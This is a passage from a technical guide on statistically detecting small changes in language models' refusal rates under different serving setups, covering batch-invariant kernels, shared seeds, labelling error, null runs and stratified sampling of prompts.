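Kadadekar tested vLLM's batch-invariant kernels on the prompts most likely to change. These were 55 cases from an earlier screen of three small models in which the label had changed with the batch condition. He ran them at temperature zero on an H100 GPU, first with standard vLLM and then with the batch-invariant kernels. Standard vLLM produced 25 text changes and 22 label flips, while the batch-invariant kernels produced none of either.

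Both modes received the same 55 cases, so the selection of cases cannot explain the difference between them. If the two modes were equally likely to produce flips, a split of 22 to 0 would have a two-sided p-value of about 0.0000005. This is good evidence that these flips came from how standard vLLM processes batches, at least for this vLLM version, GPU and set of models.

Kadadekar chose the candidates because they had flipped before, so the 22 that flipped again, 40% of the total, can't be used to estimate how common such flips are. This selection also explains why almost every change of text came with a change of label, whereas in Larsen's Qwen runs only one in ten of the prompts whose text varied also changed label. Even among the candidates, 33 did not flip again under standard vLLM, and only 15 of the 22 flips went in the original direction. Near-ties that resolve differently on new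 hardware could explain this, as could errors in the original labels.

### Deterministic serving modes

Both vLLM and SGLang offer modes with batch-invariant kernels. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the vLLM mode is still in beta and runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel chips. In an earlier version of vLLM, the mode required NVIDIA's newer H or B series. Tested models include several from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and OpenAI's two open-weight models. The mode works with seeded sampling and with models spread over several GPUs, apart from some unusual model dimensions.

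SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode. SGLang applies a request's own seed even when the mode is off, except under speculative decoding, where it applies the seed only when the mode is on. If a request has no seed, the deterministic mode uses 42. Each prompt needs its own seed, so a tester should override this default.

These modes are slower. Thinking Machines Lab's first version took 55 seconds for a job that standard vLLM finished in 26, and an improved version took 42. In September 2025 LMSYS found that the mode increased SGLang's running time by an average of 34% with its two faster attention kernels, with increases ranging from 24% to 46% depending on the kernel and the length of the text. It recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility and hoped to bring the slowdown below 20%. Both programs have changed since then, and their current documentation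 gives no speed figures, so testers should time the mode on their own machines.

Testers should also check that batch invariance works. monishver11's *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a vLLM test that compared greedy answers with and without speculative decoding. With batch invariance switched on, the answers should have been identical, but the test failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs while passing on other hardware. A simple check is to send each prompt several times with the same seed, alone and in batches of various sizes, and confirm that its answers are identical.

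Batch invariance does not make different machines produce the same output. Higher precision can help because it reduces each rounding error instead of fixing the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues estimate that full FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

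A deterministic mode can also make a test irrelevant. If a tester runs two batch sizes with batch-invariant kernels to learn whether larger batches change refusals, the test will find zero flips, because the kernels remove the effect under test. That result does not apply to a production service that uses standard kernels. A comparison of 16-bit and 4-bit weights can have the same problem. The deterministic mode would give a cleaner estimate of the effect of quantization, but in a serving condition that no user encounters. The mode resolves each near-tie the same way every time, while the production service may resolve it differently as load changes.

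It is better to estimate the shift with the production kernels first, then rerun the flipped prompts in the deterministic mode. If a flip between batch sizes disappears in that mode, batching caused it. If a flip between two sets of weights remains when all the answers are repeatable, the likelier cause is the weights or the kernels written for them. Kadadekar also recommends testing the exact setup that will serve users. If that setup already runs in the deterministic mode, there is no conflict between testing it and getting repeatable answers.

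### Measuring the surviving correlation in a pilot

In a small pilot, comparing flip rates with and without a shared seed can also show how much the pairing saves. The tester chooses prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and collects *K* answers to each under both conditions, using the same *K* seeds. For each prompt, this gives *K* pairs of answers that share a seed and *K*(*K* − 1) pairs that do not. Let *F*ₛ be the flip rate among pairs with the same seed and *F*ᵈ the rate among pairs with different seeds. The average covariance that the seed adds within a prompt is

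*C* = (*F*ᵈ − *F*ₛ)/2.

The variance of the estimated shift is then

Var(δ̂) = [ Var(Δᵢ) + (E( *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + *p*′ᵢ(1 − *p*′ᵢ) ) − 2*C*)/*K* ] / *n*.

This is the earlier formula for averaged answers with 2*C* subtracted from the answer noise. If the change of condition has only a small effect on each prompt, the shared seeds remove a fraction of approximately 1 − *F*ₛ/*F*ᵈ of the answer noise. Prompts that the model always refuses or always answers add no flips to either rate, so they don't change this fraction.

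For example, 100 borderline prompts with five seeds require 500 answers under each condition, which form 500 pairs with the same seed and 2,000 with different seeds. If 120 of the same-seed pairs and 800 of the different-seed pairs flip, the flip rates are 24% and 40%. The covariance is 0.08, and sharing seeds removes about 40% of the answer noise. Each same-seed pair is then about as informative as 1.7 pairs with independent seeds. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts gives a confidence interval for this reduction in noise, and a cautious tester would plan the main test using the lower end.

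The tester can check whether a low *F*ₛ could be due to chance by shuffling the seed labels within each prompt under one condition and recalculating *F*ₛ, a thousand times over. If the real *F*ₛ is not lower than nearly all the shuffled values, the pilot has not shown that sharing seeds has any effect.

When the correlation is close to zero, it helps to run condition A twice with the same seeds. If the two runs agree with each other but not with condition B, the change of setup has broken the coupling. If the two runs differ, the tester can send the requests one at a time to an otherwise idle server. If the answers then become repeatable, varying batches were the cause. If they still vary, the program may be ignoring the seed.

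Where setting the seeds costs nothing, there is little reason to stop, even if the correlation is weak, unless it is clearly negative.

The decision is harder when the coupling survives only in a slower mode. If that mode takes 34% longer, the same computing time produces about a quarter fewer answers, so the shared seeds must remove more than a quarter of the answer noise to be worthwhile. Even then, the noise reduction is useful only if the slower mode is also the one in production or if the tester wants to isolate a cause. Otherwise, it is better to use the production setup and average more answers to each prompt, which works whether or not the coupling survives.

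## Telling real refusal changes from labelling error and run-to-run variation

A tester may record a flip that the serving condition didn't cause, either because the labeller misread one of the two answers or because the model's answers vary by chance even under the same condition. These false flips can hide a small shift in the refusal rate. If the labeller makes more mistakes under one condition than the other, it can also make the rate appear to shift when it hasn't.

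### How label errors add flips

Suppose that the labeller gets each answer wrong with probability *e*, whatever the answer and the condition, and that its errors are independent. If it makes exactly one error on a pair of answers, it turns a match into a flip or a flip into a match. The probability of this is 2*e*(1 − *e*). The observed flip rate therefore consists of the real flips that survive and the matches that have become flips:

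observed ψ = ψ[1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*)] + (1 − ψ) × 2*e*(1 − *e*) = ψ(1 − 2*e*)² + 2*e*(1 − *e*).

For the shift, consider a condition whose true refusal rate is *p*. Its observed rate is *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*, or *e* + *p*(1 − 2*e*). Subtracting one condition's rate from the other's removes the first *e*, so

observed δ = δ(1 − 2*e*).

In the earlier example, 1,000 prompts produced 20 flips one way and 10 the other. With a 2% labelling error rate, the one-point shift shrinks only to 0.96 points, but the expected number of flips rises from 30 to about 67, with 38 one way and 29 the other. More than half of these flips are false, and McNemar's *z* falls from 1.83 to 1.17. The table shows how many prompts a test then needs to detect the shift with 80% power.

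| Label error *e* | Observed flip rate | Observed shift (points) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 1.00 | 2,350 |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 0.99 | 3,150 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.98 | 3,970 |
| 2% | 6.7% | 0.96 | 5,690 |
| 5% | 11.9% | 0.90 | 11,560 |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct biased rates. The tester uses human-labelled answers to estimate the judge's sensitivity (here, the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals) and specificity (the share of other answers that it labels correctly). If the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, the corrected shift is the observed shift divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This divisor is 1 − 2*e* when both error rates equal *e*. The correction restores the size of the shift but not the lost power, because the division enlarges the standard error by the same factor.

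Label errors distort the measured flip rate most when real flips are rare. If answers are sampled independently, a flip rate of 5% is plausible, and a labelling error rate of 0.5% would raise it to only 5.9%. The same error rate would raise a flip rate of 0.16% to about 1.2%, and most of the recorded flips would be false.

### What checks of refusal labels have found

Kadadekar's study of batch size in three small models used text patterns to label responses, and 0.51% of safety labels appeared to change with the batch condition. A reviewer then read 63 candidate changes and found that only 17 were real. The other 46 were labelling mistakes, often because the model had refused in different words, and the corrected estimate was about 0.16%. Only one person did the review, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. The review also covered only candidate changes, so it could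 not find real changes that the text patterns had missed.

A judge model can give different labels to identical text. With greedy decoding, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer every time on 154 prompts, and Larsen's judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels on 9 of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge did so on only 1 of 643 such prompts. Across all temperatures, two labels for the same text disagreed 3.6% of the time for Qwen and 0.4% for Llama. If the errors were independent, these rates would correspond to values of *e* of about 1.8% and 0.2%, so the 2% in the example is realistic for Qwen but far too high for Llama. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which Larsen thinks probably contributed to the inconsistency.

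This check misses errors that a judge makes consistently. Larsen also compared the Claude judge with Llama 3.1 70B on 35,005 answers, and the two gave the same three-way label 89.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.62, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If partial compliance does not count as refusal, Larsen's counts imply a refusal rate of 87.0% with the Llama judge and 80.4% with the Claude judge on the same answers. Changing the judge between conditions could therefore produce a false shift of more than six percentage points. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge was more accurate.

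A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is also a poor guide to its accuracy on prompts where the outcome changes between conditions. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, proves that when a judge's errors depend on the task but not on the version being judged, the observed difference between two versions depends only on how well the judge labels the tasks on which they differ. In a refusal test, those are often borderline prompts with hedged answers, where labels are least reliable. A judge can therefore label blunt refusals almost perfectly and still miss much of the change in refusal rate.

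Labelling each distinct text once and reusing the label prevents false flips between identical answers, because any label error affects both conditions equally. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 pairs in the example have identical answers, as can happen with greedy decoding. With *e* at 2%, reusing labels lowers the observed flip rate from 6.7% to about 3.5%, and the test needs about 3,020 prompts instead of 5,690. Random sampling with different seeds produces few identical texts, so the reduction there is small.

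### Errors that differ between conditions

If labelling errors are equally common in both conditions, they shrink the shift but do not reverse it, as long as the judge is better than chance. Unequal errors can create an apparent shift even when the true refusal rate is unchanged. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts under both conditions, but its refusals are less direct under B, so the judge misses 2% of refusals under A and 3% under B. The observed refusal rate falls from 88.2% to 87.3%, and adding prompts would make this false shift more likely to appear statistically significant.

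*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), which examines when companies can release a new version without an experiment on users, shows how labelling error can make an improvement look like a decline. In its example, the judge recognises 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones, and the new version raises the true pass rate by 2 points, to 65%. If the judge recognises only 87% of the new version's good answers, the measured pass rate falls by 0.25 points.

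*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives evidence that a scorer's errors can distort a comparison between prompts. The study tested whether six models made false claims about invented films, cities and scientists. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, an automatic scorer had an F1 of 0.916 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, with a maximum of 1). Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of prompting, but with so few answers per prompt type, that spread could be chance. Stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases, which compared a follow-up expressing confidence in the model's knowledge with a neutral one. By the scorer's labels, the confident follow-up raised the rate of false claims by 9.3 percentage points, but by a reference rater's labels the increase was only 2.3 points. The 95% interval for the scorer's overstatement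 was 1.3 to 12.8 points. The reference rater was also a language model, but a second one from another family gave the same 2.3-point increase.

Those conditions used different prompts, which probably change the wording of answers more than most serving changes do. A different batch size may replace individual words, but there is little reason to expect it to make refusals systematically more or less direct. The risk is greater with heavy quantization or a high temperature, because both can garble answers. In Kaplan's tests, 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were repetitive with 3-bit weights, compared with 7% at 16 bits. A judge that has to choose between refusal and compliance has no correct label for a loop of repeated phrases. Larsen found the least full compliance at temperature 1.0 and suspects incoherent answers caused this, rather than greater caution.

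Correcting the labels is harder when the labelling errors differ between conditions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) observes that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because the same calibration may not hold for both. Li tested this on successive versions of coding agents and found that applying the old version's error rates to the new one increased the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points, because the correction also magnifies any difference in how the two versions are judged. Measuring the error rates separately for each condition avoids that bias but takes many labels. Crayton corrected one difference using 48 labelled answers per condition and got an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

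### Null runs

In a null run, the tester sends the same prompts twice under condition A and labels both sets of responses as usual. The true shift is zero, so flips in the two directions should roughly balance. The total number of flips measures the combined noise from sampling, batching and labelling. For example, when Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, 1.3% of benchmark items flipped.

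A flip rate is easy to misread without a baseline of this kind. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.9% of a model's answers changed. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the 14.9% alone doesn't show gender bias. The researchers also recommend sampling the unchanged prompt repeatedly, which is closer than paraphrasing to a null run for serving conditions.

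A tester who wants to compare flip rates should run B against B as well. If all answers are independent draws, the expected flip rate between A and B exceeds the average of the two null flip rates by

E( (*p*ᵢ − *p*′ᵢ)² ),

the average squared change in refusal probability. The null run for A is not enough, because B may be less random. If the chance of refusing a prompt rises from 60% under A to 90% under B, two answers under A differ 48% of the time, but an answer under A and one under B differ only 42% of the time. A tester who looked only at the first null run might conclude that nothing had changed.

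The excess is most useful for finding changes that cancel out. In the 400-prompt example, it is 1.0 point when the borderline prompts move in opposite directions, but only 0.1 point when they all move together, in which case the net shift is much easier to detect. The formula does not apply when runs share seeds. In that case, the null run should share them too, so that it measures the noise that remains.

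Null runs made back to back on a quiet server may show less variation than null runs made on different days. *The Uncontrolled Variable* collected both sides of every comparison in a single job, because the hosted models were not deterministic even at temperature zero and no provider offered a seed. Interleaving A and B requests also keeps a change in server load from affecting only one condition.

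A null run compares two samples from the same condition, so it cannot reveal label errors that differ between A and B. If the judge mislabels responses because of B's style, a null run on A will still show no shift.

### Two reference samples and controls with known effects

Kaplan's September 2026 study of output quality combined null runs with tests of whether the measurement could detect a real loss. It compared unmodified models with versions that used quantization, speculative decoding or early exit, which skips the later layers of the model. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 220 prompts at temperature 0.7, and Llama 3.1 8B repeated the test without early exit. The prompts covered English and Chinese explanations, short programs, arithmetic and harder problems in mathematics and programming. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each answer from 1 to 7 and received only the prompt and the answer. The design had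 four main safeguards:

- **Two reference samples.** The unmodified model answered each prompt twice, and Kaplan subtracted the average of the two ratings from the rating of each modified version. With only one reference, an unusually good or bad answer had moved every version's score on that prompt together. The second reference reduced the correlation between those scores from 0.49 to 0.12.
- **A null run.** The two reference samples should have equal average ratings, however biased the judge. For Qwen they differed by 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08 for the second minus the first.
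- **A lossless implementation null.** Strict speculative decoding should keep the output distribution unchanged except for rounding. If the reference samples agree with each other but not with this version, the likely cause is a fault in the speculative-decoding software.
- **Positive controls.** Two early-exit settings had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier tests, so a working measurement should detect them again. They now lost 1.07 and 1.67 points.

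The positive controls showed that the test could detect a loss and rank the two settings correctly, but the measured losses were far from the predicted sizes. Kaplan attributes this to the switch from greedy decoding to random sampling and to the harder problems that were added. A known loss under one decoding method is therefore only a rough standard for another.

During development, the implementation null exposed two software defects that would otherwise have looked like quality losses. In the final study, the lossless version scored 0.05 points above the reference on Qwen but 0.14 below it on Llama, where the interval from −0.27 to −0.01 just excluded zero. One borderline result among four null comparisons across the two models would not be surprising. But the deficit was concentrated in the hard problems, where answers averaged 1,185 tokens with speculative decoding and 874 without it,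 which makes a fault more plausible. Kaplan could not identify the cause.

The study rated quality, so its results do not show whether any of these methods changes a refusal rate, but its two reference samples and null run can also be used to test refusals. For each prompt, the tester labels each answer 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, then subtracts the average of the two A labels from the B label. The difference can be 0.5 or -0.5, so McNemar's test no longer applies, but the paired standard error for graded scores does. If all three answers are equally variable and independent, the second reference reduces the variance from sampling answers by a quarter. Comparing the two A answers also provides a null run without generating any more.

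The implementation null needs a version of each change that should have no effect. Speculative decoding has one by design. A tester could try running a quantization program with unrounded weights, if the program allows it. A positive control needs a setup known to change refusals. A simple check of the labelling and analysis is to take a second A sample, replace refusals to 1% of the prompts with known compliant answers, and see whether the procedure finds a one-point fall.

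In October, Kaplan (2026) applied similar methods to refusals in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and asked them 35 harmful questions from HarmBench, as well as questions about self-interest and human oversight. Training on subtly harmful advice was the positive control. With reasoning on, Qwen 3.5 9B refused 79% of the harmful questions after training on correct advice and 62% after training on harmful advice.

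Each of 40 model setups answered every question twice. Comparing the two runs showed no significant difference in refusals for any setup, where chance alone would produce about two. This is evidence against large faults only, because the test could not detect shifts smaller than 11 to 23 points. The automatic refusal labels matched reviewers' labels on 71 of 72 answers. That is an error rate of 1.4%, but the 95% interval reaches about 7.5%, so the check was too small to show whether the labels were accurate enough to measure a one-point shift. On the self-interest questions, measurements of the same unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances.

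In both studies, most of the noise came from random variation in the models' answers and little from the scorer, and Kaplan concluded that more questions would improve precision more than a better judge would. In Kadadekar's review, by contrast, almost three quarters of the candidate flips were labelling mistakes. The difference probably comes from the decoding method. Kaplan sampled independent answers at temperature 0.7, which vary widely, while Kadadekar used greedy decoding, which leaves few real flips. Better labels therefore help most in greedy tests, and probably also in tests where shared seeds keep most answers the same.

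### A procedure for refusal tests

1. **Run A against A first.** The tester uses the full set of prompts and the same labelling method as in the main test. A significant shift is a reason to look for a fault before comparing A with B, although one sound null run in twenty will show one by chance.

2. **Include harmless and capability prompts.** Clearly harmless requests help to separate a loss of caution from a general change in willingness to answer. Capability questions with known answers show whether the new setup has damaged the model's output more broadly. Kadadekar used the MMLU exam, science questions and a test of truthfulness for this purpose. In his first study, 0.14% of capability labels changed, compared with 0.51% of safety labels, which seemed to show that batching affected safety more. The hand-corrected rate of 0.16% suggests that much of the gap came from the labels. Control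 prompts need the same scrutiny as the harmful ones, because a multiple-choice answer is easier to label than a refusal.

3. **Hide the condition and label each distinct text once.** The tester pools the answers from all runs, removes duplicates and anything that identifies the condition, and shuffles them. One version of the judge, at temperature zero if possible, then labels them all. Blinding cannot hide a difference in style, however, and not every judge will label everything. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test while another declined none. A judge that declines to read harmful text could leave out mainly compliant answers, so the tester should count missing labels separately for each condition and send those answers to a person.

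4. **Review the flips together with a random sample of non-flips.** At least two people should read the answers independently, without knowing the condition or the automatic label. If they saw only flips, they could correct false ones but would never find the real flips that the judge missed. Difficult cases also give a misleading picture of overall accuracy. Crayton's scorer, with its F1 of 0.916 on the balanced sample, scored only 0.669 on a sample that favoured difficult answers.

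The sample of non-flips may have to be large. If the 1,000-prompt test has 933 pairs labelled as non-flips and reviewers find no missed flips in a random 100, about 3% of the 933 could still be missed flips. That would be 28 pairs, almost as many as the 30 real flips in the example. Reviewers can skip pairs with identical answers, which cannot be flips. If 800 pairs are identical, reviewers could read all 200 others instead of sampling. If they do sample, the tester should weight each missed flip by the number of non-flips it represents and include the sampling error in the confidence interval for the shift.

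## Choosing prompts: a representative set or borderline requests

Most harmful requests get the same label under every serving condition. Some testers mainly want to know whether refusals have shifted, and they would remove these requests because they cost money to run and don't help show which condition refuses more. Others mainly want to know how much refusals have shifted, so they prefer a representative set, because only that gives the refusal rate users would see.

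### The case for dropping prompts that never flip

Kübler and colleagues argue for trimming from the signal-to-noise ratio of their paired test, which determines its power:

SNR = δ√(*n*/ψ).

Deleting every prompt on which the two conditions agree would change neither this ratio nor McNemar's *z*. The number of prompts would fall from *n* to *n*ψ, the shift would grow from δ to δ/ψ, and the flip rate would become 1. In the 1,000-prompt example, 30 prompts would remain and the shift would grow from 1 point to 33.

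Nobody knows in advance which prompts will flip, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing those that are unlikely to. They tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions. The unmodified model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.3, and on 5,604 questions it was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. They dropped those questions and compared the original model with two quantized versions. With 4-bit weights, 2,472 questions in the full set flipped, and 2,116 of them survived the trimming. With an 8-bit cache, 1,662 of 1,864 flips survived. (The paper gives the size of the trimmed set as 6,807, although subtraction gives 6,428.)

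If the flips lost by trimming were split between the two directions in the same proportion as the rest, trimming would lower the signal-to-noise ratio of the 4-bit comparison by about 7%. Cutting the set to the same size at random would lower it by about a quarter. However, the pilot took about 120,000 answers and each later run saves only about 5,500, so trimming reduces the total number of answers only after more than twenty runs. Kübler and colleagues propose trimming for testers who compare many setups.

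Theory also favours borderline prompts. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) prove that as the temperature approaches zero, a prompt whose most likely first tokens are tied becomes ever more sensitive to small changes in a model, while a prompt with one clear favourite becomes useless for detecting them. Their method sends random inputs three times each, keeps those that produce more than one first token, and monitors those for changes, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that sees only the output. But it detects any kind of change, so a near-tie between two friendly openings would serve as well as one between help and refusal. A refusal test therefore needs prompts that are borderline between the refusal and compliance labels.

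Kadadekar tried such a set for refusals by repeating his batch-size screen on an enriched subset of prompts. In that subset, 1.68% of safety labels changed, compared with 0.51% in the full set, so it produced more than three times as many apparent flips per prompt.

### What a trimmed set can miss

The 1.68% describes only the enriched subset. Someone who applied it to a service with a million similar requests a day would predict 16,800 changed labels a day instead of 5,100. Both figures include labelling errors.

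Enrichment also changes what the prompts are about. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 80% of its 20 answers had the most common label. By this standard, 89.3% of 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 hacking requests and none of 15 requests about self-harm. A tester who kept only the unstable prompts from these groups would have about 100 on copyright, 26 on hacking and none on self-harm. The test would then mostly measure how a new setup handles copyright requests. These counts are approximate because Larsen assigned the categories by keyword.

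Using the same answers both to select prompts and to compare conditions is a worse mistake. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 borderline prompts half the time under both conditions, A and B. The tester keeps the 50 or so prompts that the model refused in a pilot under A, reuses those pilot answers as the results for A, and collects new answers under B. The refusal rate appears to fall from 100% to about 50%, although nothing has changed. This is regression to the mean, in which a group chosen for an extreme result looks more ordinary when measured again. Collecting new answers under both conditions removes the false shift. Regression to the mean may also help explain why only 22 of Kadadekar's 55 selected candidates flipped again.

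Restricting the analysis to prompts that the original model refused can reverse the apparent direction of a change in refusal rate. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured refusals of 320 harmful requests from HarmBench while lowering the precision of the key-value cache. With a 3-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 12.0% of the requests it had refused at 16 bits. But its overall refusal rate rose from 65.3% to 76.6%, because it newly refused about 61 requests and stopped refusing about 25.

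The same study shows that firm refusals can disappear. Gemma 2 9B lost only 2.6% of its original refusals with a 3-bit cache but 91.8% with a 2-bit cache, and its refusal rate fell from 72.8% to 13.4%. Few services would use a setting this severe, and some of the lost refusals may have become garbled text rather than harmful help. A set of only borderline requests would probably also have shown a fall, but it would not have shown that the model lost its clearest refusals too.

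Milder changes can flip firm prompts as well. In the MMLU-Pro trial, dropping the questions that had never varied in ten runs would miss 356 flips under 4-bit weights, on about 6% of those questions. Random sampling disturbs a model differently from rounding its weights, so a prompt that is stable under one may not be stable under the other. Ten runs are also too few to rule out occasional variation. Among harmful requests, most firm prompts are refusals, which can flip only towards compliance, so a set trimmed of firm prompts tends to miss the flips that matter most for safety.

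A set of prompts chosen for one model may also work poorly for another. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) compared ways of picking a small set of questions that predicts a model's full score. When methods fitted to weaker models were used to predict the scores of stronger ones, all but one did worse than averaging a random sample. That study concerned accuracy, not refusals, but a list of borderline requests also depends on the model and setup used to choose it.

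### Sampling both kinds and reweighting

Stratified sampling is a compromise that keeps the firm prompts but tests fewer of them. The tester divides the pool into groups, called strata, samples some more heavily than others, and weights the results by the true size of each stratum. If stratum *h* contains a share *W*ₕ of the pool and the tester draws *n*ₕ prompts from it, then

δ̂ = Σ *W*ₕδ̂ₕ and Var(δ̂) = Σ *W*ₕ²(ψₕ − δₕ²)/*n*ₕ.

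Suppose a pilot under condition A collects several answers to each of 10,000 harmful requests. On 1,000 borderline requests, the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. On each of the other 9,000, which are firm, it always refuses or always complies. The tester draws 400 borderline and 600 firm prompts and collects one new answer to each prompt under each condition.

| Stratum | Share of pool | Prompts tested | Refused only under A | Refused only under B | Fall in refusals (points) |
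|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 10% | 400 | 88 | 72 | 4.00 |
| Firm | 90% | 600 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |

The weighted fall is 0.1 × 4.00 + 0.9 × 0.67, or 1.0 point. Without the weights, the tester would report a fall of 2.0 points and a flip rate of 16.6%, when the pool's flip rate is about 4.9%. With only borderline prompts, the tester would report a fall of 4 points and would not see that firm prompts account for more than half of the pool's fall.

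The standard error of the weighted estimate is 0.48 points. With 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the pool, it would be about 0.70, and a random sample would need about 2,100 prompts to match the stratified design. The estimate is most sensitive to flips in the firm stratum, where each one moves it by 0.15 points, six times as much as a borderline flip. Because there were only six firm flips, the standard error is itself uncertain.

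The best allocation makes *n*ₕ proportional to *W*ₕ√(ψₕ − δₕ²), a rule that *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to the statistician Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work. Here it gives 413 borderline prompts and 587 firm ones. The tester has to estimate the flip rates from the pilot, and a stratum that showed no variation there would get no prompts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which applies the method to checking model outputs by hand, avoids this by estimating a share as (*X* + ½)/(*m* + 1), where *X* is the number of correct outputs among *m* in the pilot. Ten out of ten then gives 95.5% instead of 100%, so the estimated variance stays above zero.

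In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead add a constant to each stratum's estimated standard deviation. They prove that the weighted estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the strata, as long as at least one item is drawn at random from each. A poor pilot therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. They also tried giving each question its own weight, but this did no better than uniform sampling because questions wrongly marked as certain in the pilot received enormous weights.

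A pilot with five answers to each of 10,000 prompts takes 50,000 answers, but stratification saves only about 2,200 in a single comparison, so a larger random sample takes fewer answers overall for one test. Stratification makes more sense when the tester will reuse the pilot many times or when people have to label the answers by hand. Liu and colleagues reduced the compute needed by running the pilot on a smaller model, and they saved an average of 22.9% of the labels on four benchmarks. Sorting prompts by category takes even less compute, since Larsen's results already suggest that copyright requests belong in their own stratum.

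Reweighting recovers the refusal rate for the pool, which may differ from the rate for real traffic. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured flips in two models that choose from fixed options, using 31,275 questions from twelve tasks. Weighting each task equally, instead of by its number of questions, raised the flip rates of the quantized versions by 26% to 36%. Public collections of harmful requests were not drawn from any service's traffic, so estimating a service's refusal rate requires weights based on what its users send.

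### Harmful and harmless requests

Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. A new setup answers 15 harmful requests that the old one refused, and refuses 15 harmless ones that the old one answered. Both changes are for the worse, but they cancel in the overall refusal rate, and McNemar's test on all 2,000 prompts gives a p-value of 1. Tested separately, each group has 15 changes in one direction and none in the other, which gives a two-sided exact p-value of 0.00006.

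Pooling harmful and harmless requests is also misleading when their refusal rates shift in the same direction. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B gave fewer harmful answers than the original, but it also refused more harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of refusing). The 4-bit version of Qwen3 4B instead refused fewer of the harmless prompts. Testers should therefore report results for harmful and harmless requests separately for each model, and include enough prompts in each group to analyze it separately.

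### Paraphrases and templates

Rewording the same request many times is a cheap way to enlarge a prompt set, but the wordings tend to flip together. If every request has *m* wordings, and ρ is the correlation between the flip scores (+1, −1 or 0) of two wordings of one request, the variance of the estimated shift grows by the same kind of factor as for pooled repeated answers, called the design effect:

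1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Suppose the 1,000 prompts with 20 flips one way and 10 the other are 50 requests, each worded 20 ways. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the set is as informative as about 345 independent prompts. The standard error rises from 0.55 to 0.93 points, and *z* falls from 1.83 to 1.07. If ρ were 1, the set would be only as informative as 50 independent prompts.

The correlation varies a good deal between test sets. Miller found that clustering raised the standard error of a model's score by 10% on one reading test and by 88% on a set of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. The second figure implies a ρ of about 0.28. These are correlations between scores, and those between flip scores may be smaller, because two wordings can both be firm refusals without flipping together. Testers should estimate ρ from their own differences or use Miller's clustered formula, which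 needs no separate estimate:

SE = (1/*n*) √( Σ꜀ ( Σᵢ (*D*ᵢ꜀ − δ̂) )² ),

where *D*ᵢ꜀ is the flip score of wording *i* of request *c*. The formula adds up the deviations within each request before squaring them, so flips that occur together count for more. In a stratified design, all wordings of a request should stay in the same stratum and enter the sample together.

Rewordings are still useful for checking whether a shift depends on how people ask. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* compared the effect of quantization on plain harmful requests with its effect on rewritten versions, and found no clear difference in any of six comparisons. If that holds more widely, a tester who wants a more precise estimate should add new requests rather than more rewordings.

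### A fixed list or future requests

Sometimes the prompts in the test are the only ones that matter. A company may have a list of requests that its model must always refuse, and it needs to know whether the model still refuses them under a new setup. If decoding is greedy and output is fully repeatable, the refusal rate on that list has no sampling error. If 20 of 1,000 listed prompts flip from refusal to compliance and 10 flip the other way, the refusal rate on the list has fallen by exactly one point. McNemar's p-value of about 0.07 is relevant only to whether other prompts of the same kind would show a fall.

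A conclusion about future requests also has to account for how the prompts were chosen. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark but not in the wider population of similar questions, and the same can happen with two serving conditions. A hand-assembled list of prompts is seldom a random sample, so the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from the number of prompts.

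A trimmed list can work well as a fixed regression test that a team runs before every setup change. But if the team keeps adjusting the setup until it passes, the result becomes less and less informative about requests outside the list.

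## How many prompts and answers are needed to detect a small shift

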